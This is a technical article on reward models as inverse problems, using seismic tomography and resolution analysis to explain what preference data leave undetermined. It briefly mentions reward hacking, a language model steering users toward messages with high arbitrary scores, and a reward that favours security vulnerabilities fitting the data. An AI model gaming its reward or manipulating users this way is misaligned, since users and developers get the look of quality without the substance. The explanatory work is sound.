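# Resolution Analysis for Reward Models: Separating What the Data Determine from What the Prior Supplies

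## Why fitting a reward model is an inverse problem

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a response a score meant to track human preference. Developers of language models fit it to people's choices between responses, then train a language model to produce text that scores highly. The choices never fully determine the score. The network's starting weights, the penalties in its training loss and the point at which training stops also affect it, and one cannot tell from the finished score which parts came from the choices and which from these other factors.

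Geophysicists face the same difficulty when they build images of the Earth's interior from earthquake records, and their standard tools for it are called resolution analysis. Machine-learning researchers have published several of the ingredients for reward models, but applying the full set of tools to the reward models behind language models is still mostly a proposal. The case for trying it is that both fields solve an inverse problem.

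### From human choices to a trained language model

Each comparison used to fit a reward model consists of a prompt and two responses. A person reads both responses and picks one, although a carefully prompted language model can supply the label instead (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026). *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, uses public datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, as well as existing reward models whose developers had used around 26 million.

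The scoring network is a modified language model. In the usual design, a small linear layer, the "head", turns the model's final internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, the reward r (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

To connect rewards with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response over another is the logistic function of their reward difference:

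P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. The formula can also be derived by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The assumed size of the errors sets the unit of reward, so a more erratic labeler produces the same pattern of choices as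 a smaller reward gap.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the preferred response 2 units higher, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 if the model scores the rejected response 2 units higher. An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

In the second stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps it near a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage began. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. According to *Back to Basics* (2024), optimizing the reward without the penalty makes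 the model's text less coherent. The penalty also limits reward hacking, in which the language model gets high scores without the quality the scores were meant to measure.

Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution of this problem. The best policy assigns a response y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how much an error in the reward can matter. With β = 0.1, a spurious advantage of 0.5 for one response over another multiplies the odds in its favour by e⁵, or about 148. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model by substituting this formula into the cross-entropy loss. The reward is then implicit in the language model, and the comparisons have just as much or as little to say about it.

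An older line of research, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from an agent's behaviour rather than from comparisons. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces it to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng proposed the more modest aim of finding a reward good enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour. The method suits language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, so it has to come from data. Demonstrations leave much about the reward undetermined, however. Even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes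 every behaviour optimal.

### Forward and inverse problems

In a forward problem, we predict observations from their causes. Given a reward, for example, the Bradley–Terry formula determines a unique probability for every possible choice. Fitting a reward model is an inverse problem because we infer the reward from the choices people made. *Computational Methods for Large-Scale Inverse Problems* (Chung and Gazzola, 2021) gives the standard linear case as b = Ax + e, where x is the unknown, the matrix A describes how measurements arise from x, e is noise and b is the recorded measurements. The task is to estimate x from b and A.

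Earlier work already describes reward learning as an inverse problem. Zeng and colleagues, writing for signal-processing engineers, say that many alignment methods "involve solving inverse problems", and give learning a preference model as their example. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes recovering a reward from an expert's policy as an inverse problem.

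Inverse problems are often ill-posed, meaning that many different answers fit the data equally well, that tiny errors in the data cause huge errors in the answer, or both. Chung and Gazzola demonstrate the second problem, called instability, on a blurred photograph and a simulated medical scan. When they add noise amounting to one ten-thousandth of the signal and invert the matrix directly, the results are useless, and the recovered photograph looks worse than the blurred one.

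Fitting a reward model has both problems, non-uniqueness and instability. Zeng and colleagues state that in general no unique reward maximizes the likelihood of the comparisons. The simplest reason is that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The instability is extreme when some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, because scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so no finite reward minimizes it.

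### The parallel with seismic tomography

Travel-time tomography is the clearest physical counterpart. *A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography* (Fichtner, Ritsema and Thrastarson, 2025) explains it for non-specialists. Seismologists divide the Earth into cells and try to estimate each cell's slowness (the reciprocal of wave speed). They measure how early or late a wave arrives compared with the prediction of a reference Earth model. This delay is the sum, over the cells the wave crosses, of each cell's slowness anomaly times the length of the path inside it. Thousands or millions of these sums form a linear system whose matrix has one row per measurement and one column per cell.

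Suppose a single ray crosses two cells, covering one unit of length in each, and arrives 2 units late. Then 2 = Δs₁ + Δs₂, which the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all satisfy. Repeating the measurement along the same path determines the sum more precisely, but dividing it between the cells requires a ray on a different path.

Comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, have the same form. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) represents each trajectory by a list of how many times it visits each state-action pair. If a trajectory's total reward is the sum of the rewards along the way, it can be computed by multiplying each pair's visit count by its reward and adding the results. A person's choice between two trajectories then depends on the difference between their total rewards, so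 the comparison's row in the data matrix is the difference between their visit counts.

Suppose a world has three state-action pairs, and a comparison offers a choice between two four-step trajectories. The first visits the pairs 3, 1 and 0 times, and the second visits them 1, 1 and 2 times. Subtracting the second set of counts from the first gives the row (2, 0, −2), so the choice carries information only about the difference in reward between the first pair and the third. It carries none about the second pair's reward, because both trajectories visit that pair once.

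| | Travel-time tomography | Trajectory comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Slowness in each cell | Reward of each state-action pair |
| One observation | Delay of one wave | Choice between two trajectories |
| Row of the data matrix | Path length in each cell | Difference of visit counts |
| An unknown drops out when | No ray crosses the cell | Both trajectories visit the pair equally often |

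Reward learning differs from seismic tomography in two main ways, both of which make the reward harder to recover. First, path lengths are never negative, so slightly lowering the wave speed throughout the Earth delays every wave. A uniform change in reward, however, cancels out of every comparison between trajectories of equal length, because their visit-count differences sum to zero. Second, a travel time is a number with a known margin of error, whereas a choice is often a single bit.

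A list of visit counts is impractical for language models, so a vector of features, z, describes the whole response instead. In a typical reward model, z is the final internal representation that feeds the head. For each comparison, u = z(preferred) − z(rejected) is the feature difference. In a linear reward model, the reward is θ·z, a weighted sum of the features with weights θ, and the probability of the observed choice is σ(θ·u). Each comparison contributes its u as one row of the data matrix, just as each ray contributes a row in the seismic problem.

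### Regularization is a prior

The data alone give no usable answer, so people who solve inverse problems add information about what the solution should look like. This is called regularization. The simplest version in seismology, damping, penalizes the squared size of the slowness anomalies. Among all the solutions of 2 = Δs₁ + Δs₂, light damping selects (1, 1) because it has the smallest squared size. The data determine only the sum, so the equal split comes from the penalty. Fichtner and colleagues write that "any form of regularization is in essence subjective."

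In a linear reward model the corresponding fit minimizes

Σ −log σ(θ·u) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²,

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The vector θ0 is the value towards which the penalty pulls the weights, and the regularization strength λ sets how hard it pulls.

This penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Suppose that, before any comparison arrives, the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean θ0 and variance 1/λ in every direction. The precision is then λ, and λ = 4 means expecting each weight to lie within about half a unit of its prior value. The prior density is proportional to exp(−(λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²). Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the observed choices, which is the product of σ(θ·u) over the comparisons. The negative logarithm of the result is the penalized loss above, apart from a constant, so minimizing that loss finds the most probable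 weights given the prior and the observed choices. *RewardUQ* uses the version with θ0 = 0 for one of its model types.

λ is easy to get wrong in practice because software usually averages the loss over the n comparisons instead of summing it. A penalty of (c/2)‖θ − θ0‖² on an averaged loss corresponds to λ = nc, so c = 0.001 with 62,000 comparisons gives λ = 62.

A constructed example with two features, one comparison with u = (1, 1), and λ = 1 shows the effect of the prior. If θ0 = (0, 0), the fitted weights are about (0.34, 0.34), and the model gives the observed choice a probability of 66%. If θ0 = (1, −1), the weights are about (1.34, −0.66), and the probability is again 66%. No test on this comparison, or on others with the same u, can distinguish the two models. But for a new pair of responses whose features differ by (1, −1), the first model assigns both responses the same reward,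 while the second has a reward gap of 2, which comes entirely from θ0, and predicts the winner with 88% confidence.

The prior also affects predictions that the comparison informs. With θ0 = (0, 0) and the same single label, cutting λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the predicted probability for the labeled pair from 66% to 98%.

### The forms a prior takes in a neural reward model

Geophysicists disagree about whether to use prior information. *SOLA tomography in a nutshell* (Zaroli, 2021) favours methods that avoid it when no well-founded prior exists, and that instead estimate local averages the data can support. A developer who trains a large network cannot avoid a prior, because ordinary engineering decisions introduce one. Below, "prior" means everything other than the preference data that shapes the fitted reward.

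An explicit penalty is the most visible form of prior, and it does not have to pull the weights towards zero. In one *RewardUQ* design, which trains several heads side by side, the penalty pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, so those weights serve as θ0. A second penalty keeps predicted rewards centred on zero, because the cross-entropy loss does not determine their overall level.

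Starting weights act as a prior even without a penalty. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started their reward model from a fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the new head started as a random linear function. For a linear head, each step of plain gradient descent moves θ by a weighted sum of the vectors u in the dataset, so any part of the starting weights orthogonal to all of those vectors never changes during training. Common optimizers rescale each weight separately and can change this part, but that change comes from the algorithm and gives no information about human preferences.

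Some reward models freeze the language model and train only the head, which imposes a stricter prior. If the frozen network gives two responses the same z, no choice of θ can give them different rewards, however many comparisons are collected. There is a separate empirical literature on what pretrained networks encode in z.

Early stopping is nearly universal. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that their reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, and *RLBFF* (2025) still limits its Bradley–Terry models to one pass for that reason. Stopping early keeps the weights closer to their starting values, much as a penalty would. For linear regression with squared error, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that gradient descent from zero, stopped after any number of steps, solves a penalized problem in which the strength of the penalty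 varies by direction. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that the expected error at the best stopping time is at most 1.22 times the expected error under the best squared penalty. Neither result covers a deep network with a logistic loss. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the idea to fine-tuned language models, where early stopping only approximately matches a penalized regression. The λ implied by one training pass is therefore an estimate, and nobody sets it directly.

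Low-rank updates limit how the weights can change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes each large weight matrix and trains only a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training cannot produce a correction of higher rank, whatever the labels are.

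A single reward model usually combines several of these, and most of them have no explicit parameter λ. The model still outputs only one number per response, so when it scores one response above another, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the gap comes from the comparisons or from the prior.

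## What preferences and demonstrations leave undetermined

The null space of a dataset is the set of changes to a reward that leave every prediction about the data unchanged. In a linear reward model, a comparison affects the fit only through θ·u, so a change v to the weights lies in the null space when v·u = 0 for every comparison. If the vectors u form the rows of a matrix with d columns, one per feature, the null space has dimension d minus the rank of the matrix (the number of linearly independent rows).

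Data can fail to determine a weight for three reasons. Suppose a reward model has three features: prompt length, whether the response is in French, and the response's formality, scored from 0 to 1.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so prompt length never differs between them and its component of u is always zero. No number of such comparisons can determine the weight on prompt length.

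The weight on French may also lie in the null space, but only because of which responses happened to be collected. If every response in the dataset is in English, the French component of u is always zero. A developer can fix this by collecting comparisons between French and English responses to the same prompt.

Now suppose formality does vary, but the two responses in each pair differ by only 0.002. The weight is then outside the null space, and infinitely many comparisons would determine it, but 62,000 are too few to estimate it precisely. The data information about this weight, the sum of w·u², is at most 62,000 × ¼ × 0.002² = 0.062, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds ¼. The standard error of an unregularized estimate is therefore at least 1/√0.062, or about 4. For a new pair of responses, one a formal letter and the other a string of slang, the formality scores differ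 by nearly 1, so an error of 4 in the weight can move the predicted preference from 50% to 98%. The resolution matrix is designed to measure such partly determined directions, which the null space misses.

### Six responses to two prompts

Suppose labelers compare three responses to prompt A with each other, and three responses to prompt B with each other, but never compare responses across prompts. To avoid assumptions about features, let each response have its own reward, which makes six unknowns. Each comparison gives a row with 1 for one response and −1 for the other.

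| Comparison | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with A2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 with A3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 with A3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 with B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B2 with B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B1 with B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The row for A1 and A3 is the sum of the two rows above it, and the same is true for B. Each prompt therefore supplies two independent rows, and the rank is 6 − 2 = 4. The data leave two dimensions undetermined, one additive constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the rewards of A1, A2 and A3 changes no prediction, and neither does adding a different constant to the rewards of B1, B2 and B3.

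The same count works for any set of comparisons. If a line joins every two responses that labelers compared, each connected group of responses has one free constant. If nobody had compared A3 with anything, it would form its own group, the rank would fall to 3, and its reward could take any value. Comparing A3 with another response to prompt A would fix this, but A and B would still have separate constants, because only a comparison across prompts, such as A1 with B1, can link the two groups. That comparison would raise the rank to 5 and leave one constant for the whole set, but the labeler would have to decide whether, say, a poem answers its prompt better than a proof answers its own.

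The constants do not affect the usual way of training a language model. In the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, adding c to every reward for one prompt multiplies every response's term by e^(c/β), and this factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose the rewards of A1, A2 and A3 are 2, 1 and 0, β is 1, and the reference model assigns all three the same probability. The best policy chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the percentages are the same if the rewards are 7, 6 and 5. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses to one prompt also gives the same result with or without the constants.

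The constants do matter when scores are compared between prompts, for example when a developer discards training examples that score below a fixed threshold, or sends a question to a stronger model because the best available answer scores poorly. Comparing two models by their average scores is also misleading if they answered different sets of prompts. In a multi-turn conversation, the model's reply influences the user's next message. If each turn's score includes an arbitrary constant for the message that began it, training on the total encourages the model to steer users towards messages with high constants.

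### Potential shaping

In tasks with several steps, a different family of changes to the reward cancels out. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

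Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for any terminal state, and replaces the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent goes from a start state with Φ = 2 through a middle state with Φ = 5 to a terminal state, where Φ = 0. The first step gains 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and the second loses 5, or 4.5 after discounting, so the total changes by −2. If the middle state has Φ = −3 instead, the first step loses 4.7 and the second gains 2.7 after discounting, so the total still changes by −2. The total for every route from the same start changes by −Φ(start), so the ranking of those routes stays the same. The constants for prompts A and B are the simplest case, in which the prompt is the start state and the task ends after one step.

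Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Engineers can therefore use it to speed up training, but nobody can infer the potential function Φ by watching an optimal agent.

### What each kind of data leaves free

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out which changes to a reward are undetectable from each common type of data. The analysis assumes infinite data, so more data of the same type would not resolve the ambiguity that remains. It also assumes that the learning algorithm's model of how people and agents behave is exactly right.

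| Data | Changes that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes in the row above, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
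| Policy of an agent that chooses better actions more often | Potential shaping; redistribution between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Policy of an optimal agent that uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

In the second row, Φ must have the same value at every start state because the theorem allows comparisons between trajectories with different start states. If labelers compare only trajectories with the same start state, as when they compare responses to the same prompt, Φ can have a different value at each start state.

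Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than error-free ones. An error-free labeler always picks the better trajectory, whether it is slightly or vastly better, and so provides only a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler makes more mistakes when the rewards are close, so the frequency of mistakes shows the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise. If real labelers err in some other pattern, part of the apparent size of each gap comes from the Bradley–Terry model rather than the data.

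A free direction is a problem only if the intended use of the reward depends on it. Skalse and colleagues treat data as sufficient for a task if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result in the task. Most of the data sources they study meet this condition when the task is to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from, but error-free comparisons do not. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for a bad, a middling and a good outcome imply the same ranking as rewards of 0, 2 and 3. An even chance of the bad or the good outcome is worth 1.5 on average under both sets of rewards, so an agent should prefer this gamble to the middling outcome under the first set but not under the second.

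Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can also produce different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 in both cases. Rewards of +100 and −100 have the same average, so they produce the same behaviour. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40% in deployment, the average becomes 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing reward between outcomes in this way can produce any average reward for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The proof requires a reward that depends on the state the agent reaches. The result has little relevance to a single response from a language model, because each token extends the text in only one way, so there is only one outcome to reward.

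Combining two types of data helps only if each determines something about the reward that the other doesn't. In a fixed environment, most types leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much a second environment can contribute. They study an agent that maximizes its discounted reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of their randomness. Such an agent takes every action with some probability and favours better ones. Suppose an observer knows its policy π(a|s) exactly, as well as α, γ and the transition probabilities T(s′|s, a). The rewards that would produce this policy are

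r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v is then the agent's value function, the total it expects to collect from each state onwards. The terms containing v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state.

With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 15 unknown rewards. The policy has three probabilities in each state, but they sum to 1, so it gives only 5 × 2 = 10 independent numbers. That leaves 5 free, one per state. This happens because an agent chooses an action both for its immediate reward and for what it expects afterwards, and the choice does not show how much each contributed.

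A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment can help distinguish between the rewards that fit the first agent's policy. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of that agent's value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with the two value functions as unknowns. In the example, this gives 15 equations in 10 unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations, with the known terms set to zero, have no solution in which both value functions vary between states. In that case, the two policies determine the reward up to a single additive constant.

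They tested this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their optimizer found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones. More observations could not have helped, since the optimizer already had the exact policy. When they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the optimizer recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

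A unique solution may still be useless if small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio between the largest and second-smallest singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly the system responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant. A very large ratio means that the data contain some information but too little to overcome noise, as with the formality score.

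### A rank test for several environments

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. For each action a, they write down the block of rows

(I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ),

where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. They then stack the blocks for all actions. With S states, the stacked matrix has 2S columns, and two agents determine the reward up to a constant exactly when its rank is 2S − 1. For 5 states and 3 actions, this means a 15 by 10 matrix of rank 9. This is null-space analysis under another name, since the test checks that the null space contains nothing except the constant.

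The test shows when a different discount factor is enough by itself. If both agents act in the same environment, the differences between the actions' transition matrices must together have rank S − 1, which means that actions must affect what happens next in sufficiently varied ways. If every action had the same transition probabilities, all the differences would be zero and a second discount factor would add no information.

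Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many agents one observes, the reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, if a delivery robot's reward includes a bonus on sunny days, the robot gets the same bonus whatever it does, so the bonus does not affect its behaviour. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the prompt is such a variable, which is another way to see why each prompt has a free constant.

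One example is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. With 400 states, the rank would have to be 799 to determine the reward up to a constant, but it is only 552. The null space therefore has 800 − 552 = 248 dimensions, including the constant. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities makes the corresponding test succeed and allows the reward to be recovered exactly. The observations are the same in both cases, so the assumption removes the ambiguity. A reward model that uses the same few weights for all prompts can remove the free constants in the same way, but the result is only as trustworthy as the assumption that those weights are shared.

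A reward that the data do not fully determine can still produce an optimal policy in a new environment. In a grid world with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not determine the reward from any number of agents. But after they observed four agents under different wind patterns, the reward they recovered led to an optimal policy under a new pattern. They give another rank test for this weaker requirement.

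Ranks are fragile when someone has to estimate the transition probabilities, because a tiny error can turn a rank of 8 into a rank of 9. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. Suppose that each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, as measured by the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). The true matrix is sure to pass the test if

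σ > ε √(2A) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where A is the number of actions and σ comes from the estimated matrix. The paper defines σ as the second-smallest eigenvalue, but the matrix is usually not square, so it presumably means the second-smallest singular value. With 3 actions, ε = 0.01 and a larger discount factor of 0.9, σ must exceed about 0.022.

### Constraints and other forms of randomness

Whether there is exactly one free number per state depends on the agent's exact objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give two counterexamples in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each with one state and two actions whose true rewards are 0 and 2.

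In one example, a safety rule forbids the agent to choose the better of two actions more than 75% of the time. An entropy-regularized agent with α = 1 would otherwise choose that action 88% of the time, so under the rule it does so exactly 75% of the time. An observer unaware of the rule would infer a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1, when the true gap is 2. Even knowing the rule, the observer could conclude only that the gap is at least log 3, because any larger gap would produce the same behaviour.

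The other example has no safety rule and replaces the entropy term with a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities. Once the gap reaches 1, the agent always chooses the better action, so gaps of 1, 2 and 200 produce identical behaviour. In both examples, the behaviour sets a minimum for the gap but no maximum. A null space always extends equally in both directions, so a rank calculation alone would miss this one-sided ambiguity.

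Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, under certain conditions on the agent's objective, a learned reward must match the true reward up to a constant to work for every small change in the transition probabilities and every setting of the safety limits. The wind experiment is compatible with this result because its reward had to work only when the wind changed. A developer who can specify the new environment in advance needs to know less about the reward than one who cannot.

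### When evaluators misjudge what they see

Everything so far assumes that people know what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025) drop this assumption in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In their model, an evaluator gives a weight to each feature they care about in an AI system's output. The evaluator's score is the weighted sum of the features they believe are present, and these beliefs can be wrong.

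The beliefs form a matrix E with one row for each output the evaluator sees and one column for each feature. A second matrix, Λ, contains the actual features of every possible output. A change to the weights leaves all the scores unchanged if it lies in the kernel (null space) of E. Multiplying the changes in that kernel by Λ gives their effects on the true values of outputs, and Lang and Forré prove that these effects are exactly the remaining ambiguity. If the analyst already knows a restriction on the weights, only changes that respect it count.

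A belief model is called complete when the ambiguity is zero. The ambiguity is guaranteed to be zero if the actual features of every possible output are a linear combination of the features that the evaluator believes the shown outputs have. It can therefore be zero even when the evaluator is wrong about individual outputs, provided the analyst knows what the evaluator believed.

One of their examples concerns an evaluator who reviews four blocks of code.

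| | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Block 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are the strengths the evaluator perceives. Block 4 contains a security vulnerability, but the evaluator overlooks it, so the vulnerability column is all zeros. The scores therefore do not determine the weight on vulnerabilities, and a reward that favours them fits as well as the true one. If the evaluator also reviews a fifth block and notices its vulnerability, the new row is (1, 0, 0, 1), the rank rises from 3 to 4, and the ambiguity disappears despite the mistake about Block 4.

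A numerical version of the example shows the error that results if the analyst wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. The true weights are −5 for vulnerability, −2 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity, and the evaluator scores the first four blocks 1, 4, 0 and 3. The evaluator misses the vulnerability in Block 4, but the analyst knows about it and enters the block's row as (1, 0, 0, 1). The matrix now has full rank, and its unique solution wrongly gives vulnerabilities a weight of 0. A null-space test finds no ambiguity because it is applied to the wrong matrix. The fifth block reveals the error because it has the same row as Block 4 but a score of −2 instead of 3. A least-squares fit then gives vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5, half the true penalty, while the correct belief matrix gives −5.

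Nobody has an exact belief matrix for real evaluators. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can be used instead if it is complete and can reproduce everything the true one can. They make a preliminary proposal to build such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained model. Their main results assume that evaluators give numerical scores, although an appendix covers choices in a special case.

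### A learned variance adds a free scale

Some recent reward models predict a variance as well as a mean for each response, in order to represent disagreement among labelers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that this creates a new ambiguity. In a Gaussian reward model, the perceived quality of a response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

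N((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes nothing. A gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives a probability of 76%, and so does a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 10. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because it fixes the size of the noise in advance.

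Fang and colleagues state the result with one multiplier and one additive constant for the whole model. Because the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, the same algebra allows the multiplier and the constant to differ between prompts. So when two responses answer different prompts, the one with the larger predicted variance is not necessarily more controversial.

Their remedy is to ask two yes-or-no questions about every response in an additional dataset: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Under the normal distribution, these frequencies place the mean one standard deviation above τ₁ and exactly at τ₂. The mean is therefore 1 and the standard deviation is 2. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the numbers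 of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds each threshold, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

These answers fix the multiplier and the additive constant together. They also remove the free constant for each prompt, as long as the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt.

In tests on four datasets in which labelers often disagreed, the method improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them. But existing preference datasets rarely include answers to such questions, so Fang and colleagues generated the answers with other reward models or with language models acting as judges. The new reward model's scale therefore comes from another model's scores, and human comparisons still do not determine it.

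## The resolution matrix and how to read it

The resolution matrix, which measures partly determined directions such as the formality weight, is based on an idea from the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert. In the late 1960s, they asked which averages of the Earth's structure the measurements can determine, instead of searching for the one Earth model that best fits them.

### Averages that the data determine

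A finite set of numbers about the whole Earth, such as its mass, moment of inertia and vibration frequencies, cannot determine its density at every depth. Backus and Gilbert (1968) showed how to tell whether such a set determines the structure apart from fine detail, and how to find the shortest length scale it can resolve at a given depth. Minkoff (1996) explains in *A computationally feasible approximate resolution matrix for seismic inverse problems* that the solution is generally not unique at each point, but its averages may be. Backus and Gilbert (1970) accounted for measurement errors and found that averages over narrower ranges of depth have larger errors.

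Menke (2022), in *The Linearized Resolution Matrix*, gives a small example with three unknowns and two measurements:

d₁ = m₁ + m₂ and d₂ = m₂ + m₃.

Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to the unknowns changes neither measurement, so the measurements don't determine any single unknown. They do determine three weighted averages, each roughly centred on one of the unknowns: ½m₁ + ½m₂ = ½d₁, ¼m₁ + ½m₂ + ¼m₃ = ¼(d₁ + d₂), and ½m₂ + ½m₃ = ½d₂. The weights in these averages, (½, ½, 0), (¼, ½, ¼) and (0, ½, ½), form the rows of a resolution matrix. Multiplying the true values by this matrix gives the blurred version of them that the measurements determine.

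### Deriving R for a linear reward model

The same reasoning works for a linear reward model. *RewardUQ* already uses the matrix F + λI to put error bars on the rewards from a linear head, and the resolution matrix needs only the same ingredients. Suppose that the labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights θ_true. At the fitted weights θ̂ the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, which means that

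Σ (1 − σ(θ̂·u)) u = λ(θ̂ − θ0).

The left side is the comparisons' pull on the weights, and the right side is the prior's pull. A comparison pulls harder when the model gives the observed choice a low probability.

Near θ_true the loss is almost quadratic, because a straight line with slope w approximates the logistic function well over a short distance. The left side then becomes s − F(θ̂ − θ_true), where F is the sum of w·u·uᵀ and s is the value of the left side at θ_true. Collecting the terms in θ̂ gives

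θ̂ = Rθ_true + (I − R)θ0 + (F + λI)⁻¹s, where R = (F + λI)⁻¹F.

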